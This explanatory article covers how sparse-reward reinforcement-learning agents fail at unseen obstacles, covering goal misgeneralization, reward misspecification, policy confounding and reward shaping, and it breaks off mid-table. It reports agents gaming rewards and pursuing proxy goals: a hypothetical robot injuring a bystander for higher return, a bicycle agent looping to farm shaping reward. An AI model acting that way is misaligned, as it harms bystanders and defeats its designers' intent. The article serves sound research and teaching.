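# How reinforcement-learning agents trained on sparse rewards behave when they meet new obstacles

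## Sparse rewards, new obstacles and the ways an agent can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, simulated vehicles and robots. In many of these systems the reward is sparse, meaning that the program receives it only when it reaches its goal. After training, the program may encounter an obstacle that was absent from the environments it trained in. It may then stop making progress, break something, or get round the obstacle skilfully but end up in the wrong place.

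### How an agent learns from reward

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard formal account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number, the reward, and a description of the new situation. The rule it uses to pick actions is its *policy*. For a tiny problem the policy can be a table, but for a robot it is usually a neural network that turns camera images or sensor readings into actions. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

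An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as one run through a maze, after which the environment resets. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. R₁ is the reward for the action at step 0, R₂ the reward for the action at step 1, and so on, so the reward for the action at step t is weighted by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one per cent.

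An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows what happens without discounting. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. One explanation is that the robot receives the same total reward whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the rewards don't favor a faster escape. Either a discount factor below 1 or a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze fixes this.

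### Why designers reward only the goal

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a study of tasks whose necessary intermediate steps earn no reward, notes that only a few papers on sparse rewards define the term. It usually means a reward that stays at zero, or at a small constant penalty per step, until the agent reaches the goal. A *shaped* reward adds signals along the way.

In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) define a sparse and a shaped reward for the same task. The agent is a point that has to travel across a 10-by-10-unit square to a randomly placed goal, and 95% of the layouts contain a line-shaped obstacle. The sparse reward is 500 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The shaped reward adds twice the distance the agent moved closer to the goal in that step and subtracts 2 for each collision.

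The argument for a sparse reward is that it specifies the goal and leaves the route open. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces, which may learn to capture them and still lose the game. The argument is stronger when there are obstacles, because getting round one often means moving away from the goal for a while, and a reward for closeness penalises that. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) gives this reason for using a sparse reward to train a robot with steerable front and rear wheels. Its reward was not purely sparse, however. It also subtracted 10 points whenever the robot came within five centimetres of an obstacle, since a reward for arriving carries no information about what the robot should avoid hitting.

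A sparse reward gives the agent little to learn from. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and if it never reaches the goal, every episode earns the same reward and nothing marks one action as better than another. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains this in terms of gradients, the directions in which training should adjust the network. When every step earns the same −1, there is no meaningful gradient to compute. In Gassert and Althoff's experiments, a standard algorithm learned nothing from the sparse reward alone. With the shaped reward, the agent moved towards the goal but still failed to settle on the exact spot.

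Other results are less stark. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared sparse and shaped rewards for an agent that turns a sample to a target orientation, using five training runs for the learning curves. The sparse reward slowed training, but the agent eventually performed as well as it did with the shaped reward.

Engineers have also found ways to make learning from sparse rewards easier. *Hindsight experience replay* keeps the sparse reward but takes an episode in which the agent missed the goal, relabels a place the agent did reach as the goal, and trains on the result as a success. In *RoboBallet* (2025), which plans the movements of several robots at once, this worked about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward, so the designers did without shaping. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on learning manipulation from a few demonstrations, instead uses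 *potential-based shaping*, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and φ scores how promising a state is. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one, whereas additions without this form can change which policy is best.

Sparse rewards are still widely used. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten recent works on robot learning that use only sparse rewards.

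### A rescue robot and a blocked corridor

Suppose a simulated rescue robot searches a building. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching a victim and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. An episode ends when the robot reaches a victim or time runs out. In training, the victim usually lies at the end of a corridor, and the trained robot gets there at t = 20, for a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

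At deployment, rubble blocks the corridor. No training episode contained rubble. An agent that detours through the neighbouring rooms reaches the corridor's end at t = 60, for a return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. The drop from 0.82 is due to the longer route, not a fault in the policy.

At least four outcomes are possible. For the fourth, we assume that the robot can also force its way through a damaged wall and arrive at t = 30.

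| What happens | Return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes at the rubble until time runs out | 0 | Capability failure |
| It takes the detour and finds the victim at the corridor's end | 0.55 | Success |
| It takes the detour to the corridor's end, while the victim lies in a side room | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| It breaks through the wall, brings the ceiling down on a bystander and reaches the victim | 0.74 | Reward misspecification |

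The returns are a poor guide to the verdicts. Two different failures both earn 0, and the robot that injures someone earns the highest return of the four. Finding out what went wrong therefore requires looking at the behaviour as well as the return.

### Telling the failures apart

A *capability failure* means that the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal in the new situation. Gassert and Althoff give the simple example of a hand-written controller that always heads straight for the goal. It is optimal when nothing is in the way, but when an obstacle blocks the line, it stops at the last free position and stays there. A trained network is more complicated than this controller, but a robot pushing at rubble is stuck in much the same way.

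In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct. The rescue robot's reward was correct because the robot received it only for reaching victims. But in training, going to the victim and going to the end of the corridor required nearly the same behaviour, so a policy that did the latter earned nearly the full reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the effect and a formal test for it.

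One experiment shows both failures in a single agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated landscape full of obstacles. During training, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and received one penalty after another. The agent's inputs included those penalties, so it had access to information that something was wrong.

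Shah and colleagues require only that the network's behaviour fit the wrong goal and not the intended one; nothing inside the network needs to correspond to a desire. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. In the rescue example, the robot may drive past the side room because its network cannot recognise a person lying anywhere but at the end of a corridor, having never needed to. Under the stricter definition that would be a capability failure, however smoothly the robot drove. From outside, it would look identical to a robot that could recognise the person but pursued the wrong goal. To tell the two cases apart, Shah and colleagues provisionally suggest checking whether a little extra training would bring out the missing ability.

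*Reward misspecification* differs from both because the fault lies in the reward the designer wrote. That reward has no penalty for injuring bystanders, so the robot breaks through the wall because the dangerous route scores 0.74 against 0.55 for the other, and training used no other measure. More practice with rubble would not help, and might well make the robot quicker to choose the wall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a wrong objective and a wrongly generalized one as the two general ways that reward maximization leads to misaligned behaviour, and notes that they can occur together. For example, a robot could break through the wall to reach the end of a corridor where there is nothing to find.

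Whether a failure counts as misalignment depends on the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, reserves the word for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. Harm that the system causes unknowingly is a *mistake*. The plan uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle detect it. Such causes fall into two broad groups: faulty inputs to training, such as a wrong reward function, and flawed cognition, such as a wrong internal goal. On this reading, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization are both forms of misalignment, while a robot that is merely stuck at the rubble has made a mistake. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because one could also trace the stuck robot's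 failure to its training, which contained no rubble. The plan acknowledges that its categories overlap.

Langosco and colleagues describe the risks of capability failure as those of accidents due to incompetence. They reason that an incompetent agent does harm only by accident, while a competent agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The sphere experiment fits this view, since doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while competently following the wrong partner scored far below zero. But accidents can also do severe harm, as a heavy machine that keeps pushing at unstable rubble can kill someone.

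A more practical reason to keep the two kinds of failure apart is that fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimate is systematically off, it also makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. With a better map of the detour, for example, the rescue robot would reach the empty end of the corridor sooner.

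### What a new obstacle changes

Rubble in a corridor is only one kind of surprise, and it helps to sort surprises by what they change.

Sometimes the change affects only what the agent sees. For example, dust settles on a robot's camera or smoke fills the corridor, but the building and the robot's movements stay the same. The upside-down view in the sphere experiment was this kind of change.

The world may also respond differently to the same action. The robot tries to drive forward but does not move, because something is in the way or a track is slipping. The track is part of the robot, but Sutton and Barto count motors and linkages as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides eleven changes of this and related kinds for simple grid worlds. In one, a locked door stops opening with its usual key and needs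 a different one. In another, the agent has to repeat the pick-up command before it works.

The goal may also be somewhere new, like the victim in the side room. *NovGrid* includes this case, and Langosco and colleagues made the same change in CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin is worth 10 and everything else 0. In training the coin was always at the right end of the level, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

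The rubble combines an unfamiliar sight with an unfamiliar response, so the robot's failure alone does not show which of the two caused it. The rubble also leaves the victim at the corridor's end, so a robot that seeks victims and a robot that seeks corridor ends take the same detour, arrive at the same moment and receive the same reward of 0.55. Researchers would have to move the victim to tell the two robots apart.

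Balloch and colleagues also sort surprises by how they change the length of the best available solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, as when the rubble delays the earliest arrival from t = 20 to t = 60. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* leaves its length unchanged. Shortcuts are easy to overlook, because an agent that keeps fetching a key for a door that is now unlocked still reaches its goal. In *NovGrid* the agent may keep learning after the change, and the measurements include how well it recovers. A robot that enters a collapsed building with a fixed policy cannot keep learning.

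In all of these cases, an agent may meet either a new arrangement of familiar obstacles or a new kind of obstacle. A program generates the levels of CoinRun, so an agent can face a level it has never seen, but it has met the same types of walls and enemies many times. If the rescue robot's designers had scattered rubble through random corridors during training, the robot would have practised detours, and the blocked corridor at deployment would also be a new arrangement. Because training included no rubble, the blocked corridor is a new kind of obstacle. Good results on new arrangements are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle new kinds of obstacles, even though both can be called "generalization".

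Some cases fall in between. The door that needs a different key is a familiar object with unfamiliar behaviour. The rescue robot would face a similar problem if pushing had always moved the light debris in its training, but the rubble in the corridor looked the same and was too heavy to move.

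## Theory: why training leaves behaviour at a new obstacle undetermined

None of the rescue robot's training buildings contains rubble, so a policy that would drive round rubble and one that would push at it until time runs out can act the same way throughout training and earn the same return, about 0.82. The designers therefore cannot tell from the return which policy the robot has learned.

### States that training never visits

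The individual training updates have the same gap. Many algorithms adjust the network by following a *policy gradient*, which Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, writes as

∇J = E[ (∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)) · Q(s, a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after doing so. ∇ marks the direction in which to change the network's weights, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur while the agent follows its current policy. A state that never occurs has no term in the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages any action there.

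The network still produces an action in such a state, because it computes an output for any input. Training adjusted its weights on other situations, so the action is an extrapolation.

A toy policy with two inputs shows how training can leave behaviour at a new obstacle undetermined. The input c is 1 when the robot is in the corridor, and f is 1 when the floor ahead is clear. The robot drives forward with probability σ(w₁c + w₂f), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the training corridors both inputs are always 1, so only the sum of the two weights affects what the robot does. Weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3) both make it drive forward 95% of the time. At the rubble, f drops to 0, and the robot drives forward 95% of the time with the first weights but 50% of the time with the second.

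Gradient training that starts with both weights at zero would produce neither robot. Since the two inputs are always equal during training, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the weights are (1.5, 1.5) when their sum reaches 3. The resulting robot drives into the rubble 82% of the time. Its behaviour at the rubble depends on how the sum is split between the weights, which was determined by the starting weights and the update rule, since the reward fixed only the sum. A real network has far too many weights for anyone to work out by hand how it will extrapolate.

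The argument so far also applies to dense rewards, because a bonus for getting closer to the victim still arrives only in states that the robot visits.

Sparsity matters more for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Such an agent visits the rubble, but if it finds no reward there, it is in the same position as an untrained network that never reaches its goal. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out, every Q in the formula above is then 0, so the gradient is 0 too, however bad the policy is.

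Random trial and error is a slow way to find a detour. Suppose a robot has four options at each move and only one sequence of ten moves leads round the rubble. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so at ten seconds a try, a physical robot trying them at random would need about four months on average to succeed once. Most buildings have more than one way round, which improves the odds, but the odds still fall quickly as the detour gets longer.

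A newly trained robot may be worse at getting past a new obstacle than one that picks its moves at random. Suppose it drives forward 97% of the time and picks each of the other three moves 1% of the time, which worked well in clear corridors. If the detour around the obstacle begins with three particular moves, none of them forward, the random robot makes them once in 64 tries on average and the trained robot once in a million.

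*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a related result for a chain of states with the reward at the far end. For some policies that are far from optimal, the gradient and many higher-order derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the task. Averaging over more episodes would not help, because the exact gradient is itself this small. The gradient is also small when a policy is close to optimal, so an engineer who sees very small updates can't tell from this alone whether the robot's policy for the building is nearly optimal or far from it.

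### Policy confounding

An agent can also fail in a place that it visited many times early in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, attribute this to the agent's own routine. Once the agent always takes the same paths, some information it needed earlier becomes redundant, and the network may stop using it. The paper calls this effect *policy confounding*.

Their theory concerns a network's *state representation*, meaning the part of its observations that the network uses. A representation is *Markov* if it contains enough information to predict the next reward and the next represented state, whatever state the agent is in and whatever action it takes. It is *π-Markov* if it contains enough information to make these predictions in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any of its variables would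 stop it from being Markov.

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that for every policy π and every minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no additional variables, and in some cases strictly fewer. In the extreme case of a policy of standing still, the agent stays in the same place and gets the same reward at every step, so it can predict both without observing anything.

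Standing still is a bad policy, but good policies can also do without essential information. The Frozen T-Maze, a small grid world, is an example. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel to the right-hand end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can see its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

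While the agent is still exploring, it may reach any cell after either signal, so it must remember the colour to know which goal to choose. Later it consistently goes up at the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then takes the shortest path along that side. From the second step on, its location is enough to identify the signal. A network can therefore forget the signal, turn towards whichever goal its current path leads to, and still earn the highest possible return.

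Location and signal are correlated only because the agent keeps to its routine. An observer who watches the trained agent reach the green goal always sees a reward of +1, but one who places the agent there may see +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues define confounding by this difference between watching and intervening. They also prove that any π-Markov representation that uses only some of a minimal representation's variables is confounded by the policy.

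To test this, they trained agents in the ordinary maze and then put ice in the middle, which made an agent on the upper path slip to the lower one and vice versa. The ice created no new places, so an agent could have walked the same zigzag in the original maze, and agents probably did early in training.

The results, averaged over ten training runs, depended on the algorithm. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced. Agents trained with it at first improved in both versions of the maze, but as they committed to one path per signal, their return on the ice fell while their return in the ordinary maze stayed high. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) also learns from a stored buffer of older experience, and agents trained with it performed optimally in both mazes long after they had settled on a policy.

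The researchers also checked whether the PPO agents had stopped using the signal. They gave the network the same recent observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, swapping the colour changed the probabilities a lot in the top-right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, the swap had no effect there, but its effect at the start of the maze had grown. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general loss of skill would not produce that pattern.

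A second environment, Diversion, is closer to the rescue robot's problem. The agent crosses a maze with two rows and normally stays in the top one, so it can ignore the part of its input that shows the row. In the test, a sign blocks the way and forces the agent into the bottom row. PPO agents failed here too, although the input showed the row at every step and the task required no memory.

Suau and colleagues also describe an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies, depending on the order. It usually fetches coffee by a direct corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead. It got around the obstacle, but failed at the task because the detour led through a room where it had always made copies.

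A policy can also lead the network to rely on information that has nothing to do with the task. If the agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can choose every action from the number of steps taken. A rescue robot that navigated by step count would fail even if debris only delayed it for three steps, because it would make its next turn three steps too early and hit a wall. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which game-playing agents used the game's timer and the clouds in the background as cues.

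The remedies tested all expose the network to a wider range of paths. DQN agents whose buffer held the last 100,000 experiences kept performing well on the ice. With a buffer of 10,000, their performance fell because the buffer soon held only experiences from the latest routine. Even with the small buffer, the problem was solved when the agents continued to choose a random action 10% of the time. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones had the same effect.

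Noise also helped in Diversion but not in a third environment, Key2Door, where the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other. In training the agent always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it is close to the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key. Too much noise also changes which policy is best, and where mistakes are dangerous, designers may not be able to allow random actions at all.

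In a version of this corridor from Suau's 2025 paper, even an agent that moves at random holds the key 83% of the time when it is in the cell next to the door. The corridor's layout creates most of the correlation, and random moves do not remove it, which suggests why noise was not enough.

The same paper examines a detail of the training algorithm. Many policy-gradient methods replace Q in the update with the *advantage*, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the situation the agent is in. The usual reason for this is to make the updates less noisy. Suau shows that it also counteracts policy confounding. If Φ is what the network retains of state s, the advantage equals

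A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ)) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ) is the share of this state and action among the cases that the network does not distinguish, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. The factor in front is smaller for more common cases, which reduces the weight of the agent's routine relative to rare exceptions.

In the key example, suppose that the network looks only at the agent's location. At the cell next to the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update weighted by Q therefore pushes the network towards moving right whenever the agent has the key, and makes no correction when the agent moves right without it. The advantages behave differently:

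| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, it rarely arrives without the key, but when it does, the correction is more than a hundred times as strong as the reinforcement for arriving with it.

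In experiments on the same three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual paths, while those trained on Q did well only on their usual paths. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it had failed in the earlier study. According to Suau, this is because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of training data before using them, which cancels the effect. When he compared agents trained with and without this step in Key2Door, those trained with it did badly in the test. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

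The researchers built these small environments to bring out the problem. Suau and colleagues leave open how often it occurs in realistic settings, and Suau warns that using advantages does not guarantee that a network will rely on the right information. Still, agents trained on the same reward in the same maze differed in whether they coped with a forced detour because of the size of a buffer, some random actions and one rescaling step. A sparse reward therefore cannot be the whole explanation for such failures.

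### Proxy goals that cost almost nothing in training

Policy confounding gives the agent a shortcut in how it chooses its actions, but an agent can also learn a shortcut in the goal itself. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study when a policy that pursues a proxy goal can appear well trained.

Their answer depends on how many levels distinguish the two goals, where a level is one concrete layout of the environment, such as a single building. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less true reward there than the best policy would, by more than a chosen margin C. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

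The rescue robot's true goal is to reach the victim, and its proxy goal is to reach the end of the corridor. A building is distinguishing if the victim is in a side room and non-distinguishing if the victim is at the corridor's end, whether or not rubble blocks the way. Training in a thousand non-distinguishing buildings with blocked corridors could therefore make the robot excellent at detours without giving it any reason to look for people.

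Theorem 1 makes this precise. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the assumption is only that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its average true return is more than βC below the best.

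The proof constructs such a policy. In every distinguishing level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy goal but falls short of the best true return by more than C. In every other level, it follows any course that is optimal for the proxy goal, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the shortfall is zero in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so it averages at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, the shortfall exceeds C in a fraction β of the levels.

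Suppose the victim is not at the corridor's end in 1% of training buildings and 80% of deployment buildings, but is always 20 steps away. The best policy earns 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 in every building. A robot that always drives to the corridor's end earns the same when the victim is there and 0 otherwise.

| | Victim elsewhere | Best average return | Return of the corridor-end robot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
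| Training | 1% | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.008 |
| Deployment | 80% | 0.818 | 0.164 | 0.654 |

A loss of 0.008 is easy to overlook. A robot that finds every victim but always arrives one step late loses the same amount, since each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%. A quick test could also miss the problem. In 100 buildings drawn from the training mix, there is a 37% chance that the victim is at the corridor's end every time, in which case the robot gets a perfect score.

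The calculation assumes that the best policy is given the victim's location at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same assumption in Theorem 1, where the policy can observe the whole level. A robot that had to search the side rooms would take more than 20 steps, so the best achievable return would be lower and the corridor-end robot would fall short of it by somewhat less.

The proof uses only the fact that returns lie between 0 and 1, so it applies whether or not rewards are sparse. If a designer added rewards for every metre of progress towards the victim, the corridor-end robot would miss out on those too in 1% of buildings. But once the returns were rescaled to between 0 and 1, its average loss would still be at most 0.01.

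Whether training rules out the proxy goal depends on how the share of distinguishing levels compares with the precision of training. If there are none, as in the CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then α = 0 and the condition holds even for ε = 0, so even perfect optimization would not rule out the proxy goal. If there are a few, perfect optimization would rule it out, but training that stops slightly short of perfect might not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 2, that minimizing regret in the worst levels avoids the problem, provided that the training process can find those levels.

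### Which of the permitted policies training finds

Theorem 1 proves that a policy with the wrong goal can be near-optimal in training, but it does not prove that training will produce such a policy. The policy that always finds the victim is also near-optimal in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are describing a possibility and do not model the *inductive bias* of training, which is its tendency to reach some solutions over others that score equally well.

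Langosco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. They argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions are easy to meet but not sufficient, so in their view the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because the proxy's features are simpler or because it provides more frequent feedback. The second reason implies that a sparse reward could make misgeneralization worse, but they present it as an expectation, not a finding.

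Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, try to turn the idea of simplicity into mathematics. They study an idealized learner that spreads its confidence over all possible policies and updates it as data comes in. Leaving out the smaller terms and a scaling constant, the learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

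n·G + λ·log n

where n is the amount of data, G is the policy's regret, and λ measures its complexity. λ is low when many small changes to the network's weights leave the regret almost unchanged. Because n grows much faster than log n, a simple policy with some regret can win at first and lose to a more complex policy with less regret later on.

For the rescue robot, suppose that "go to the corridor's end" is simpler than "go to the victim" by an illustrative 10 units of λ. If the victim is somewhere other than the corridor's end in 1% of training buildings, the simpler policy has a regret of 0.008, and the learner switches to the better policy at about n = 11,400. If the victim is elsewhere in 30% of buildings, it switches at about n = 220. If the victim is always at the corridor's end, the regret is zero and the learner never switches. A small share of buildings that distinguish the two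 policies can therefore be enough in principle, but may require far more training than the designers planned for.

Actual training doesn't work like this idealized learner, so Elliott and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a grid world where an agent searches for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Then it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. In the last phase, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced a competent agent that headed for the corner. Because most episodes had the cheese at a random location, the experiment does not show how long the middle phase would last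 if such episodes were as rare as 1%.

Brown and Young (2026) tested more directly which goals agents acquire, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs included objects with colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

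The agents' preferences were largely consistent, even though nothing in the training reward determined these choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

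The mazes contained no new kind of obstacle, and the agents were small networks, so their particular preferences may not carry over to a rescue robot. But if the robot's behaviour is undetermined in the same sense, it need not be random. Brown and Young predicted much of their agents' behaviour from a simple model of the training history, in which a few variables represent how strongly the agent is drawn to each feature. They needed to know what the agents had trained on and in what order, which cannot be inferred from the reward function alone.

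## Comparisons of sparse and shaped rewards

If the reward doesn't determine how an agent behaves at a new obstacle, a designer might try making the reward more detailed. That would help only if sparsity caused the problem. Sparsity stops some agents from learning at all, but it is much less clear that it makes a well-trained agent worse at new obstacles.

### Failing in training and failing afterwards

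Li, Lu and Meng (2021), in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation via Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot to cross a circle eight metres wide while five simulated people also crossed it. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and a penalty for hitting people or coming uncomfortably close, but no reward for progress towards the far side. Starting from random behaviour, it learned to avoid people but never reached the far side.

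The same kind of reward was enough once the robot had successes to learn from. With 3,000 episodes from a conventional planner in its memory, the robot reached the far side every time without a collision. Two other versions used no demonstrations. One added a penalty for distance from the goal, and the robot arrived in 78% of episodes and hit someone in the other 22%. The other used hindsight replay and a first stage of training with only one person, and the robot arrived in 97% of episodes and hit someone in 3%. The version with the distance penalty also changed the rewards for arriving and for collisions, so the penalty was not the only difference.

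The test crowds were of the same kind as the training crowds. A robot that never learned to cross would fail at a new obstacle, but it would also fail in a clear corridor, so its failure is not evidence about the effect of new obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues argue that agents favour proxies with more frequent feedback. Their argument concerns agents that do learn, such as one that is rewarded for opening chests and learns to collect keys. A denser reward, given at every step for getting closer to the victim, doesn't separate the goal of reaching the victim from the goal of reaching the corridor's end if the victim lies there in every training building. The two distances are then the same, so the agent earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues.

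A shaped reward would help more in the rare training building where the victim lies in a side room. The robot would start losing reward soon after it drove past the door, whereas with a sparse reward it would finish the episode with no reward.

### Shaping terms as proxies

A shaping term is a proxy for what the designer wants, and an agent may pursue it instead of the goal. In one case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward over and over.

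In the master's project *Can deep reinforcement learning help robots avoid unexpected obstacles?*, Lewis (2025) trained simulated robots among obstacles that were only sometimes dangerous. The dense reward gave better results overall than the sparse one, but agents still tended to linger near the goal and collect rewards until the last time step. Despite the title, the robots met these obstacles during training.

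Designers can also keep the reward sparse and make the training environment easier to learn in. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared this with reward shaping for agents that learned in one run without resets. On all tasks, agents trained with a sparse reward in a modified environment did better in the test environment than agents trained with a shaped reward. The paper's explanation is that badly chosen shaping can change which policy is optimal.

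### Why potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of the known bugs in reward shaping to additions that are not potential-based. A potential-based addition has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the *potential* of state s. The potential might be minus the distance to the goal, or it might count completed subgoals.

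Over a whole episode, the discounted additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels, provided the potential counts as zero once the episode is over. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so riding in circles gains nothing over a whole episode. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

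The 1999 paper also proves that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. Gassert and Althoff added a distance term and a collision penalty to their sparse reward. The distance term is potential-based, because they do not discount rewards, but the collision penalty is not. Researchers still use potential-based shaping. For example, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the sparse reward of a grid world with a locked door.

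The same cancellation limits how much shaping can discourage proxy goals. In each building, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the best policy's return as to the return of the robot that always drives to the corridor's end, so the robot's average return in training is still 0.008 below the best policy's. Shaping gives feedback earlier, which may help training find the better policy, but it doesn't increase that policy's advantage.

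### The blocked corridor with a distance reward

Suppose the rubble stops the rescue robot ten metres short of the victim. The robot moves one metre per step, and the detour to the victim takes 50 steps, the first five of them back down the corridor. Let Φ be minus the straight-line distance to the victim in metres, and count discounted rewards from the moment the robot reaches the rubble.

| | Shaping, first step | Shaping, first five steps | Shaping, whole episode | True reward | Total |
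|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the rubble | +0.10 | +0.49 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the detour | −0.89 | −4.26 | 10 | 0.61 | 10.61 |

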